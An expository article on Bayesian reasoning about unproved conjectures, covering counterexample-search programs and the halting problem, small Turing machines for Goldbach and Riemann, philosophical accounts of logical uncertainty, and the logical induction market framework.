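# Bayesian reasoning about unproved mathematical conjectures and programs that may never stop

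## Conjectures as programs that stop only if the conjecture is false

A mathematical conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved or refuted. Many famous conjectures are claims about every whole number. A programmer can often turn such a claim into a short program that checks the numbers in order and stops only if it finds one that breaks the claim. The conjecture is then true exactly when the program runs forever. A mathematician who is 95 per cent confident in the conjecture should therefore be 95 per cent confident that the program will never stop.

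Bayesian reasoning treats confidence of this kind as a probability and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. It is usually applied to things like weather, disease and dice. Here it is applied to the outcome of a calculation whose every step is fixed by the code, and the evidence is typically that a very long search has found nothing so far. The subject draws on logic, the foundations of probability and computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do. Software engineers face a similar problem when a program has passed every test and they have to decide how far to trust it.

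### The Goldbach search

The standard example is Goldbach's conjecture, which goes back to a letter that Christian Goldbach sent to Leonhard Euler in 1742. Its modern form is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 10 = 3 + 7 and 28 = 5 + 23. A program to look for an exception needs only a few lines.

```
n = 4
repeat:
    found = no
    for p = 2 to n/2:
        if p is prime and n - p is prime: found = yes
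    if found = no: halt
    n = n + 2
```

For each n the inner loop tries finitely many values of p, so every single test comes to an end. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then there is a smallest even number that is not the sum of two primes. The program works through the finitely many even numbers below it, arrives at it, finds no pair and halts. Suppose instead that the conjecture is true. Then the program finds a pair every time, adds 2 and carries on. To halt means to stop after finitely many steps, and this program halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false. (The computer in the argument is an idealised one that never runs out of memory or time.)

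Calude and Calude, in *Evaluating the Complexity of Mathematical Problems*, describe programs that search for counterexamples for several problems, some solved and some open. Their program for Fermat's Last Theorem tries positive whole-number solutions to xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ with n above 2, and stops at the first that works. Their program for the four colour theorem generates planar maps and stops at the first that needs more than four colours. Both theorems have been proved, so we know without running the programs that neither will ever stop.

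### What a run can prove

If the Goldbach program halts, its run proves the conjecture false, because the last value of n is an even number that anyone can check, given enough time, is not the sum of two primes. If the program never halts, there is no finished run to show. Logicians classify statements by this difference, which *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains in terms of witnesses. A Σ₁ statement has the form "there is a w that passes this check", and producing w proves it. "This program halts" is Σ₁, with the finished run as its witness. A Π₁ statement has the form "every n passes this check", where a computer can carry out the check for each n in finite time. A single n that fails refutes the statement, but checking values one by one can't prove it, however many pass. "This program never halts" and Goldbach's conjecture are both Π₁.

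A finite run can prove that a program will never halt if it returns to exactly the same state, memory included, because it must then repeat itself forever. This does not help with Goldbach's conjecture, because the program testing it keeps increasing n and so never returns to an earlier state.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method closes the gap. The halting problem asks, of any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input, and Turing's theorem is that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. The usual modern proof is short. Suppose such an algorithm existed, and call it H. Write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite: D loops forever if H answers "halts", and halts if H answers "runs forever". Now give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D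 does the reverse, so H is wrong about at least one program. (Turing's own version, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* notes, concerned whether a machine would ever print a given symbol.)

Turing proved that no single algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but he did not show that there is some program whose behaviour nobody can ever work out. Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025) correctly says that any method that works for some programs will fail for others, but its further claim that in some cases no method will work needs more care. For a single program the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial algorithms (print "yes" or print "no") gives it correctly. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) explains that a problem counts as decidable if a suitable algorithm exists, whether or not anyone can construct it.

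A proof can settle whether such a program halts. In his 1965 doctoral dissertation, James Randels described a machine that would search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *Cryptids*, a volunteer-run catalogue of small machines tied to hard problems, nobody knew whether the machine would halt until Andrew Wiles's proof of 1994. The proof implies that it never halts, which no run of the machine, however long, could have established.

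### Unresolved and undecidable

Goldbach's conjecture is unresolved, meaning that nobody has yet proved or refuted it, and that could change at any time. "Undecidable" is a much stronger term with two technical senses. A class of questions, such as the halting problem, is undecidable if no algorithm answers all of them. A single statement is undecidable relative to a stated set of axioms if it can be neither proved nor refuted from them.

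People most often confuse the two senses when discussing the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. John Conway proved in 1972 that for a family of generalised Collatz rules, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a given starting number reaches 1. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, point out that this does not imply that any particular unresolved machine with Collatz-like behaviour is independent of the standard axioms. Similarly, Conway's theorem is a reason to wonder whether the original Collatz conjecture is independent of those axioms, but it does not show that it is.

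Some statements about simple searches are undecidable in the second sense. For example, a program could list the consequences of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and halt if it reaches a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the program runs forever.

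If Goldbach's conjecture were neither provable nor refutable in ordinary arithmetic, it would be true, because ordinary arithmetic can refute it if it is false. In that case, some even number n greater than 2 would not be the sum of two primes, and the finite calculation that checks every possible pair for n could be written out as a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the conjecture fails.

The argument uses only the part of the assumption about refutation, and it works for any Π₁ statement. But if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that Goldbach is irrefutable, because it could then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Proving Goldbach this way would therefore require stronger assumptions.

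### Which conjectures have this form

Goldbach's conjecture has the Π₁ form on its face. The Riemann hypothesis does not. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a certain function of complex numbers, the zeta function, takes the value zero (apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros) only at points on a single vertical line. Nothing in that suggests checking whole numbers one by one. But mathematicians have found equivalent statements that do allow it, and *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two. Guy Robin's, from 1984, is an inequality about the sum of the divisors of n, for every n above 5040. Jeffrey Lagarias's, from 2002, covers all positive n:

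σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) log Hₙ, with equality only at n = 1,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32, so 12 passes, narrowly. A program that works through n = 1, 2, 3, … and halts at the first clear failure will halt exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is false.

A program that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false will now almost certainly never stop. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every deduction. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that the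 proof is valid and that the statement proved is the original hypothesis. Playtech's *Un matematician anunță că a rezolvat cu ajutorul AI o problemă veche* adds that two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof while some further checks were still running. People are still far from understanding the proof, and Alpöge himself does not yet follow all of it.

The twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, is hard to express as a program that stops only if the conjecture is false. Calude and Calude observe that a program that prints twin primes may run forever either because there are infinitely many pairs or because it has printed the last pair and keeps searching for another. The conjecture has the form "for every N there is a twin pair beyond N", with no limit on how far beyond N one may have to look. If the program had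 already printed the largest pair, no finite check would reveal it.

The Collatz conjecture has the same two layers, since it says that for every starting number there is some number of steps after which it reaches 1. It could fail in two ways. A starting number might fall into a loop other than 4, 2, 1. A program can find such a loop and halt, so the claim that there are no other loops (listed on the bbchallenge wiki as "weak Collatz") is Π₁. Or a starting number might climb forever without repeating, in which case a program following its orbit would never halt. The number 27 climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to get down to 1. Someone who has only watched an orbit rise for a trillion steps cannot tell whether it will eventually reach 1, as 27 does, or is a counterexample. For the same reason, the argument that an irrefutable Goldbach conjecture would be true does not carry over to Collatz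 or to twin primes, either of which could be false without being refutable in arithmetic.

A conjecture that appears to have two layers may have a one-layer equivalent. The Riemann hypothesis did not look like a claim about divisors until someone proved it equivalent to one, and Calude and Calude leave open whether the twin prime conjecture has a one-layer equivalent. The wiki's contributors encode two-layer conjectures with a weaker notion than halting, called quasihalting. They mark one state of a machine, and the machine quasihalts if it eventually stops returning to that state. A machine that enters the marked state once for each new twin prime pair quasihalts exactly when there is a last pair. Running it cannot settle the question either way, because nobody can observe that a visit is the last.

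### How small the programs are

Researchers have competed for years to make these search programs as small as possible. Calude and colleagues measured size in bits, and an early version of their Goldbach program, written for a simple idealised computer, took 3,484 bits. Most later work uses Turing machines, the model of computation that Turing invented for his proof. Such a machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a finite number of states. The current state and the symbol under the reading head determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Researchers measure the size of these programs by the number of states.

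In 2016 Adam Yedidia, then a student at MIT, built the first explicit machines, with 4,888 states for Goldbach and 5,372 for Riemann. His supervisor, Scott Aaronson, announced them in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. Within days, commenters on Aaronson's blog found a 43-state Goldbach machine, and then a 27-state one. By the end of May, Aaronson had reported a 744-state Riemann machine in *Three announcements*.

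A machine with an error in its encoding may not correspond to the conjecture, so its designer's claim needs checking. Yedidia "verified" the 43-state machine by talking to its authors about what each part was for and watching it behave that way in a simulator. The 27-state machine had no serious independent check until Leng (2024), in *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, proved in Lean that it halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Leng then reduced it to 26 states by noticing that two were identical, and to 25 by removing a case that could never arise. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) cites the 25-state machine as formally verified. By October 2026 the bbchallenge wiki listed a 21-state Goldbach machine and a 95-state Riemann machine from Google DeepMind, but neither had been independently verified, so 25 is the number to rely on for Goldbach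 for now.

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a blank tape. As Dos Santos and colleagues explain, an n-state machine that is still running after BB(n) steps will therefore never stop. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle Goldbach by running the 25-state machine for that many steps. However, even BB(6) is unknown (BB(5) is 47,176,870), and the sequence grows faster than any computable function. Aaronson, replying to a reader who had noticed this shortcut, thought nobody would determine such a value without solving Goldbach first.

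A machine's state count also doesn't measure how deep its conjecture is. Aaronson remarks that once somebody proves a conjecture, a one-state machine that loops forever is equivalent to it. If Alpöge's proof stands, the smallest Riemann machine now has one state.

### How far the searches have gone

Yedidia's machines ran for about a day without halting. Aaronson warned readers not to take comfort from this, because a machine built with the same tools to test whether all perfect squares are less than 5 took more than an hour to reach the counterexample 3² = 9. Running time by itself is almost worthless as evidence. The number of cases checked is what matters, so people write fast programs and use a great deal of hardware.

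Goldbach's conjecture is usually cited as checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸, the limit that Tomás Oliveira e Silva's computation reached in 2013. *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2* (2026), an online fact-check, says that the Gridbach project extended the range in 2025 and that the conjecture was still open in March 2026. For the Riemann hypothesis, the large computations check the zeros directly. David Platt and Timothy Trudgian's 2021 computation, the one usually cited, found that all nontrivial zeros up to a height of about 3 × 10¹² lie on the critical line. For Collatz, the usual limit is 2⁷¹, or about 2.4 × 10²¹, which David Barina reported in 2025. Later records may exist for the Riemann hypothesis and Collatz.

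The Collatz figure is a different kind of result from the Goldbach one. A Goldbach search would identify any counterexample it reached and halt, but a Collatz search that reached a starting number whose orbit grows forever would keep computing that orbit and never report a refutation.

### Credence and Bayes's rule

Some philosophers doubt that a probability strictly between 0 and 1 makes sense for Goldbach's conjecture, which is already either true or false. Mathematicians still quote such probabilities. Before the checks on Alpöge's proof were complete, James Maynard of Oxford put the likelihood that it was correct at 98 to 99 per cent, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). The bbchallenge wiki gives one unresolved six-state machine a 2/5 chance of halting.

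A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, that is meant to obey the rules of probability. Under these rules, someone who is 98 per cent confident that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct must be at least 98 per cent confident in the hypothesis, because the hypothesis is true if the proof is correct and may be true even if the proof is faulty.

Bayes's rule governs how a credence should change. Write C for the conjecture and E for a new piece of evidence. The credence in C before the evidence is the prior, P(C), and the credence afterwards is the posterior, P(C | E):

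P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / [ P(E | C) P(C) + P(E | not C) P(not C) ].

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the conjecture is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the conjecture is false.

Suppose a Goldbach-type conjecture has a prior of 0.6, and a program has checked every case up to some limit without finding a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, the program was certain to find none, so P(E | C) = 1. If it is false, the program finds none only when the first counterexample lies beyond the limit. The probability of this, given that the conjecture is false, is the tail probability, assumed here to be 0.5. The posterior is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75. If the program had halted on a counterexample, the posterior would have been 0.

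The clean search raised the credence from 0.6 to 0.75, and the size of the increase depended on the tail probability. Raising the credence from 0.6 to 0.99 with a single search would require a tail probability of about 0.015. Raising it to 1 would require a tail probability of exactly zero, which means being certain in advance that any counterexample would lie within the range checked.

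## What a probability can mean when the answer is already fixed

The worked example at the end of the last section gave a conjecture a prior of 0.6 and a tail probability of 0.5. Both numbers look strange because the conjecture is already true or false, and arithmetic fixes what the search will find before anybody runs it. There is a short argument that standard probability theory allows neither number.

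### Shalizi's argument

In *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi starts from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 definition of probability, which almost everyone has used since. The definition needs a set Ω of possible outcomes, a collection of subsets of Ω called events, and a function P that gives each event a number from 0 to 1. For the roll of a die, Ω has six members and "the roll is even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. Combining events with "and", "or" and "not" must always give another event.

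To give a conjecture a probability, we need a suitable sample space Ω. Shalizi's first premise is that its members would have to be something like mathematical worlds, in each of which every mathematical statement is either true or false. His second is that the same axioms hold in all these worlds. If they didn't, a disagreement between worlds would show only that different axioms have different consequences. Let R be the set of worlds in which the conjecture is true.

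If the conjecture follows from the axioms, it is true in every world, so P(R) = 1. If the axioms refute it, it is true in none, so P(R) = 0. Either way a Bayesian has nothing to learn. The remaining possibility is that the axioms neither prove nor refute the conjecture. It is then true in some worlds and false in others, and P(R) can lie strictly between 0 and 1. But no theorem can change it. Any theorem T holds in every world, so P(T) = 1 and

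P(R | T) = P(R and T) / P(T) = P(R).

This applies to searches for counterexamples. The axioms of arithmetic imply that 28 is the sum of two primes, and they imply the same of every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸. A search that finds no counterexample therefore finds none in every world, including any world where the conjecture is false. So the tail probability, which is the probability of a clean search if the conjecture is false, is 1, and the search leaves the probability of the conjecture unchanged.

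Shalizi's example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was open when he wrote. If the Lean proof announced in November 2026 stands, the hypothesis has always been a theorem of Lean's axioms, and by his argument the only probability for it consistent with those axioms was always 1.

If the axioms can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, it is still true of the ordinary whole numbers, and the program searching for a counterexample runs forever. Shalizi treats such a conjecture as having no unambiguous truth value, but the worlds in which it fails satisfy the axioms only by including extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one, and the counterexample is one of these. So even where his framework permits a probability of 0.6, that number is not a credence about whether the program will halt.

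He considers whether R might not be an event, because the reasoner recognises only events that it can easily deduce from the axioms. The reasoner could then bound the probability of R from below by events inside R and from above by events that contain it. But every event of this kind has probability 0 or 1, so for an unsettled conjecture the bounds are 0 and 1, which is no help. Weakening the definition to allow only finite combinations of events doesn't help either, because every proof is finite.

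The assumption here, which philosophers call logical omniscience, is that the reasoner already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner, if it accepted the usual axioms, would have been certain of Fermat's Last Theorem as soon as Fermat wrote it down. Shalizi concludes that the Bayesian agent is a very bad model of a human mathematician. Most defenders of probabilities in mathematics agree with him and drop omniscience, but they disagree about what should replace it.

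### A bet on a digit of pi

In *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (2001), the philosopher David Corfield asks the reader to choose between two bets at the same odds. One wins if the trillionth decimal digit of pi is anything from 0 to 8, and the other wins if it is 9. Nobody had computed pi that far at the time, but any sensible person would have taken the first bet.

Yet if the digit is 9, that follows from the series π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). A logically omniscient reasoner would then be certain of the 9 and take the second bet. A satisfactory account should let someone who hasn't done the calculation assign a probability of about 1/10 to the digit being 9. It should also explain where the 1/10 comes from and how it changes when they do the calculation.

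### Good and Hacking: credences that wait for the working

The statistician I. J. Good held that a probability can change through thought alone. In one of his examples, the rules of chess already determine who wins from a given position with best play, but a player's probability of winning can change as she analyses the board. Good called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". He rejected the assumption that a reasoner's probabilities already reflect everything that follows from what it knows. On his view, the probability that the trillionth digit is 9 is 1/10 before the calculation and 0 or 1 after it.

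This describes what people do but gives them little guidance, as Daniel Garber shows in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). Suppose a reasoner gives a hypothesis h a credence of 0.4 and "h and e" a credence of 0.3, and then discovers that h entails e. The two credences now have to be equal. The reasoner can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. So the discovery may count against h, make no difference to it or count in its favour, and the evolving-probability model does not determine which. A finished calculation of a digit is an easy case because it leaves only one possible answer, but most mathematical discoveries bear on a conjecture less directly.

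Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* weakens the standard that a reasoner must meet at any one moment. According to Corfield, Hacking sets out a range of positions, with omniscience at the strong end. At the weak end, a reasoner may give a non-zero probability to any statement that it does not know to be false, in a strict sense of "know". A reasoner can know p, know that p implies q, and know that the rule for combining them is valid, and still not know q because it has never put them together. Hacking drops the premise that every possibility a reasoner considers must obey all of logic, and requires each possibility to obey only the logic that the reasoner has worked out.

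Hacking's proposal therefore permits a credence of 1/10 that the digit is a 9. It also permits a credence of 0.99, if the reasoner has worked out nothing about the digits of pi that counts against it. So the proposal avoids classing the sensible bettor as irrational, but it also allows many unreasonable bets.

### Garber: entailment as something to be learned

Garber wanted to keep the ordinary rules of probability, including Bayes's rule, and apply them to logical discoveries. He started from a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised. In 1915 Albert Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Known evidence has probability 1, and conditioning on something with probability 1 doesn't change any other probability. The arithmetic is the same as in Shalizi's treatment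 of theorems. So it seems that the anomaly could not have raised Einstein's confidence in his theory, although it plainly did.

Garber answered that Einstein had learned something new, that his theory entailed the old observation. If so, assuming that reasoners are logically omniscient causes problems in science as well as mathematics. Garber also thought it plainly absurd to call people irrational for not knowing the least prime above one million while excusing them for not knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress.

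His device is to treat "A entails B" as a single unanalysed sentence, which for the purposes of the calculation may be true or false. He compares the result to a hand-held calculator, built for one problem, rather than a scientific robot that has to reason about everything. The members of Ω are no longer complete mathematical worlds. They are the combinations of true and false that the reasoner has not ruled out for the few sentences in the problem. To connect the new sentence with its intended meaning, Garber adds one requirement:

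P(B | A and "A entails B") = 1.

Anyone who is sure of A and sure that A entails B must be sure of B. Garber shows that a reasoner can meet this requirement, obey all the rules of probability and still give "A entails B" a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

The same approach resolves the Goldbach-type example. The example has two sentences, "the conjecture is true" and "the search up to the limit finds nothing". The reasoner knows that a counterexample would refute the conjecture, which leaves three possible states.

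| Conjecture | Search up to the limit | Credence before | Credence after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Finds nothing | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| False | Finds nothing | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| False | Finds a counterexample | 0.2 | 0 |

Two of these three states are mathematically impossible, but the reasoner doesn't know which two. As in any standard probability calculation, the credences add up to 1, and the last column comes from dividing each of the first two credences by their total, 0.8. Shalizi's argument does not apply here, because Garber rejects the premise that the members of Ω must be worlds in which all the axioms and their consequences hold.

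For the digit of pi, there are ten states, one for each value the series might entail, and each gets a credence of 1/10. Calculating the digit eliminates nine of them. However, the device gives no reason why the ten credences should be equal. Garber admits that it also captures only a small part of what entailment means. His requirement allows a reasoner to be certain that A entails B and that B entails C while doubting that A entails C. The user has to notice such connections and add them by hand.

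Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that Garber's solution to the Mercury puzzle has serious internal difficulties and that no solution of its type can work. The dispute is about whether discovering an entailment explains how old evidence supports a new theory. The three-state table does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because there the reasoner learns the result of a search that nobody had run before.

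### Franklin: two links between the same statements

James Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, holds that evidence supports a conclusion to a definite degree, as a matter of logic. If evidence e entails a conjecture h, then P(h | e) should be 1, and in mathematics e often entails h before anyone has noticed. It is therefore harder for Franklin than for someone who regards credences as personal opinions to explain how a mathematician can meanwhile say that e supports h only fairly well.

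Franklin replies that two statements can stand in more than one logical relation. Before the Greeks developed deductive geometry, someone could have measured many equilateral triangles, found that each had three equal angles, and inferred that the next one would too. Geometers later proved that equal sides entail equal angles. The earlier inference was not a bad one, because the measurements still supported the conclusion inductively even though the deductive link had been there all along. Franklin therefore rejects the step from "e entails h" to "e gives h only complete support".

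The known digits of pi show no pattern, and each value from 0 to 9 turns up about equally often. This gives inductive support of about 1/10 to the trillionth digit being a 9. The digit can also be deduced from the series for pi, but the bettor hasn't followed that deduction. Unlike Good and Hacking, Franklin can explain why 1/10 is a better credence than 0.99.

This is hard to write down because the rules of probability give P(h | e) a single value, which is 0 or 1 if e includes the series. A second, inductive value needs a different function or a limit on which entailments constrain the function, and Franklin provides neither in his reply. This would probably not trouble him much, since he thinks the qualitative principles of evidence matter more than the numbers. The principle he values most, which he takes from the mathematician George Pólya, is that a conjecture becomes more likely when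 someone finds that one of its consequences is true, but saying how much more likely requires numbers.

### Gowers: one statement among many

Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, begins with a coin that has already landed and is hidden under someone's hand. It is definitely either heads or tails, but a probability of 1/2 still makes sense because the toss is one of many that could be made. For a similar case in mathematics, he takes the 201st to 205th digits of 2¹²⁰⁰, adds the five-digit number they form to 1,000,000 and asks whether the result is prime. About 7 per cent of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before looking at the digits he gives it a 7 per cent chance. The digits are 06441 (if he counted correctly), and 1,006,441 is prime.

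This choice was not random. Gowers arrives at 7 per cent by treating the number as one of a class that people could have picked by similarly arbitrary recipes. The recipe matters because the last five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰ would have guaranteed an even number, and five consecutive digits from the decimal expansion of 1/7 would never have given a prime. Someone who notices such a feature should move the number to a different class and change the probability.

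Conjectures such as Goldbach's are harder to place in a class. Gowers suggests that when mathematicians call one of them probably true, they are judging less whether it is true than whether there is a reason for it to be true or false. Under what he calls the no-miracle principle, a surprising pattern in mathematics needs a reason. If such reasons are rare, the pattern probably doesn't occur. Gowers recognises that whether a reason exists is also a fixed fact, so he again appeals to a class, this time of similar would-be miracles, only a small proportion of which have an explanation.

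Gowers thus drops Shalizi's premise that the outcomes must be mathematical worlds. The outcomes are instead numbers, digits or statements of a certain kind, and the mathematics is the same for all of them. For the digit of pi, the class is the set of positions in the decimal expansion. About one known digit in ten is a 9, and a bettor who hasn't seen the trillionth digit knows nothing that distinguishes its position from the others. This explains the 1/10 more clearly than any of the other replies do.

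But this approach needs a good class of statements, and a famous conjecture may not have one. The blog post *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) makes the problem precise by treating a probability as the output of an approximation algorithm, the best estimate available to a reasoner with limited computing power. For a single statement, the best algorithm prints 1 or 0, whichever is right, and needs almost no computation. Over an infinite class of statements, one algorithm can be better than another, but its answer on any one statement doesn't affect that judgment. A forecaster who gives every digit of pi a 1/10 chance of being 9 can have an excellent record over a million digits, but there is no comparable record for Goldbach's conjecture.

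### Losing money to a better mathematician

The usual argument for omniscience is about betting. Bayesians call a reasoner's credences coherent if they would never lead the reasoner to accept bets that together lose money in every possible state of the world. Mathematical facts are the same in every logically possible state, so it seems a coherent reasoner must be certain of all of them.

Suppose a reasoner with a credence of 1/10 that the trillionth digit of pi is 9 will buy or sell, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if it is. If the digit is 9, an opponent can buy the ticket and make 90p. If it isn't, an opponent can sell the reasoner a worthless ticket and make 10p. An opponent who knows the digit can therefore guarantee a profit, but one as ignorant as the reasoner can't, because they don't know whether to buy or sell. An opponent can now look the digit up, since Gowers puts the known expansion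 at 62.8 trillion digits.

Compare a reasoner who gives 0.6 to "the digit is 9" and 0.6 to "the digit is not 9". An opponent can sell this reasoner a £1 ticket on each for a total of £1.20 and pay out exactly £1, without knowing anything about pi. Here the fault is in the credences themselves. In the first case, the reasoner loses only because someone else knows more mathematics. Corfield points out that a better-informed opponent can take your money just as reliably on a question of physics or the date of the next general election, and nobody concludes that your credences were irrational. (He does advise against offering odds on a decidable statement to the readers of a mathematics bulletin board.)

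Bruno de Finetti, who developed the view of probability as personal uncertainty, accepted that people can be uncertain even about simple mathematical truths. Corfield imagines someone who gives "91 is prime" a credence of 0.6. If the same person also gives 0.6 to "7 × 13 = 91", an opponent who sees that the two can't both be true can sell them a £1 ticket on each for 60p, collecting £1.20 and paying out only £1. Seeing this takes more mathematics than the trick with "9" and "not 9", but far less than working out a trillion digits of pi. The betting argument therefore doesn't establish how much logic a rational person must know.

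According to Corfield, Hacking holds that a reasoner should get information when it is worth more than it costs, whereas omniscience would require the calculation whatever it cost. Suppose our bettor can choose either side of the 10p ticket after finding out the digit. There is a 1/10 chance of making 90p and a 9/10 chance of making 10p, so the expected gain is 18p. The bettor should look up the digit first if that costs less than 18p, but not if it costs more. By the same principle, a bettor should look down before betting on the colour of their own socks.

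### What Shalizi's objection still demands

In an addendum to his post, Shalizi discusses *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics*, in which Corfield openly gives up logical omniscience. Shalizi complains that Corfield never explains which formalism should replace standard probability theory or what the members of Ω would be. He thinks Corfield hasn't appreciated how much of the usual machinery he is discarding.

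That is a fair complaint about Corfield, and it applies to Good and Hacking too. It is much weaker against Garber, who says what the members of Ω are and keeps every rule of probability. But Garber provides a separate small calculation for each problem, after a person has decided which sentences and logical connections to include. A mathematician's beliefs about primes involve thousands of connected statements, and each new proof or calculation may affect many of them. A full replacement would have to specify which connections a reasoner with limited time must respect, and how its credences should change as it works out more of them.

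The missing formalism would also have to specify where the numbers come from. Somebody has to make up a probability for the known results on the supposition that the conjecture is false, and Shalizi describes this part of the problem as crippling. In the three-state table, we did this by splitting the 0.4 for "false" into 0.2 and 0.2. For a digit of pi, the many other digits we know give us a reason to treat the ten values alike. We have no such record for how far out the first counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be if there were one, so we have to guess, and the posterior of 0.75 depends directly on that guess. Logical induction, an algorithm published in 2016, is an attempt to build this formalism, with credences that improve as proofs arrive.

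## Algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved statements

Garber's method needs a person to choose the sentences and write in the connections between them. An algorithm that replaced the person would have to hold credences in every sentence of arithmetic and improve them as proofs came in. The logician Haim Gaifman goes part of the way in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004). He ties a reasoner's probabilities to the finite set of sentences the reasoner is currently working with. The credences must respect every logical connection that can be derived inside the set, but they may ignore a connection whose proof uses sentences outside it. For example, someone whose set leaves out 7 × 13 = 91 may give "91 is prime" a credence of 0.6, but must lower it to 0 when that equation is added. Gaifman accepts that such probabilities change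 with context.

This restricts the credences a reasoner may hold at one stage. A full account also needs a rule for how those credences should improve from one stage to the next, which logical induction supplies.

### Credences as prices

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, treats credences as prices in a market for shares in sentences. A share in Goldbach's conjecture is worth $1 if the conjecture is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 98 cents is a credence of 0.98. Each day the algorithm posts new prices and must buy or sell any number of shares at those prices. Pₙ(φ) denotes the price of the sentence φ on day n.

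A theorem prover keeps a growing list of proved statements. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that writes an order each day to buy or sell some number of shares of each sentence. The order is a formula whose inputs are the prices up to and including that day's. The formula must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the prices changes the order only slightly. A trader therefore can't jump from buying one share to selling one share at exactly 60 cents, and must pass through smaller orders as the price changes. A trader is efficient if it writes its order for day n in time bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

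Some shares will never be settled, because the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world plausible on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that is consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed by day n true. The trader's net worth in that world is its cash, plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each such share it has sold without owning.

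A trader exploits the market if the values of its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the market always sells shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. If the proof appears on the list on day 10, the most the trader ever risked was the $4.50 it had paid for nine shares by day 9. From day 10 on, it gains 50 cents a day at no risk. The trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a bounded loss, so this market is not a logical inductor.

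The criterion allows the market to lose money to someone who knows more mathematics, provided that person's total profit stays finite. For example, an opponent who has looked up the trillionth digit of pi can buy underpriced shares until the price rises to the correct level. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that an efficient bookmaker must not be able to win arbitrarily large amounts without risking arbitrarily large amounts. This is much weaker than the betting condition that seemed to require omniscience.

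Shalizi asked what the members of Ω would be if mathematical worlds were ruled out. Here they are the plausible worlds, in which very little mathematics has to hold at first. On day 1, 28 is not the sum of two primes in some plausible world, but the growing list of theorems later eliminates that world. But the prices on any one day need not follow the rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues allow a market to price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 on day 17 and ψ alone at 0.01, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 per cent. The criterion ensures only that traders eventually remove such errors.

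### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm begins with a list of all the efficient traders. No general method can determine from a program's text whether it always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial f and stops the program after f(n) steps on day n. If the program has written a valid order by then, the trader places that order. Otherwise, it makes no trades that day. Trader number k starts trading on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day.

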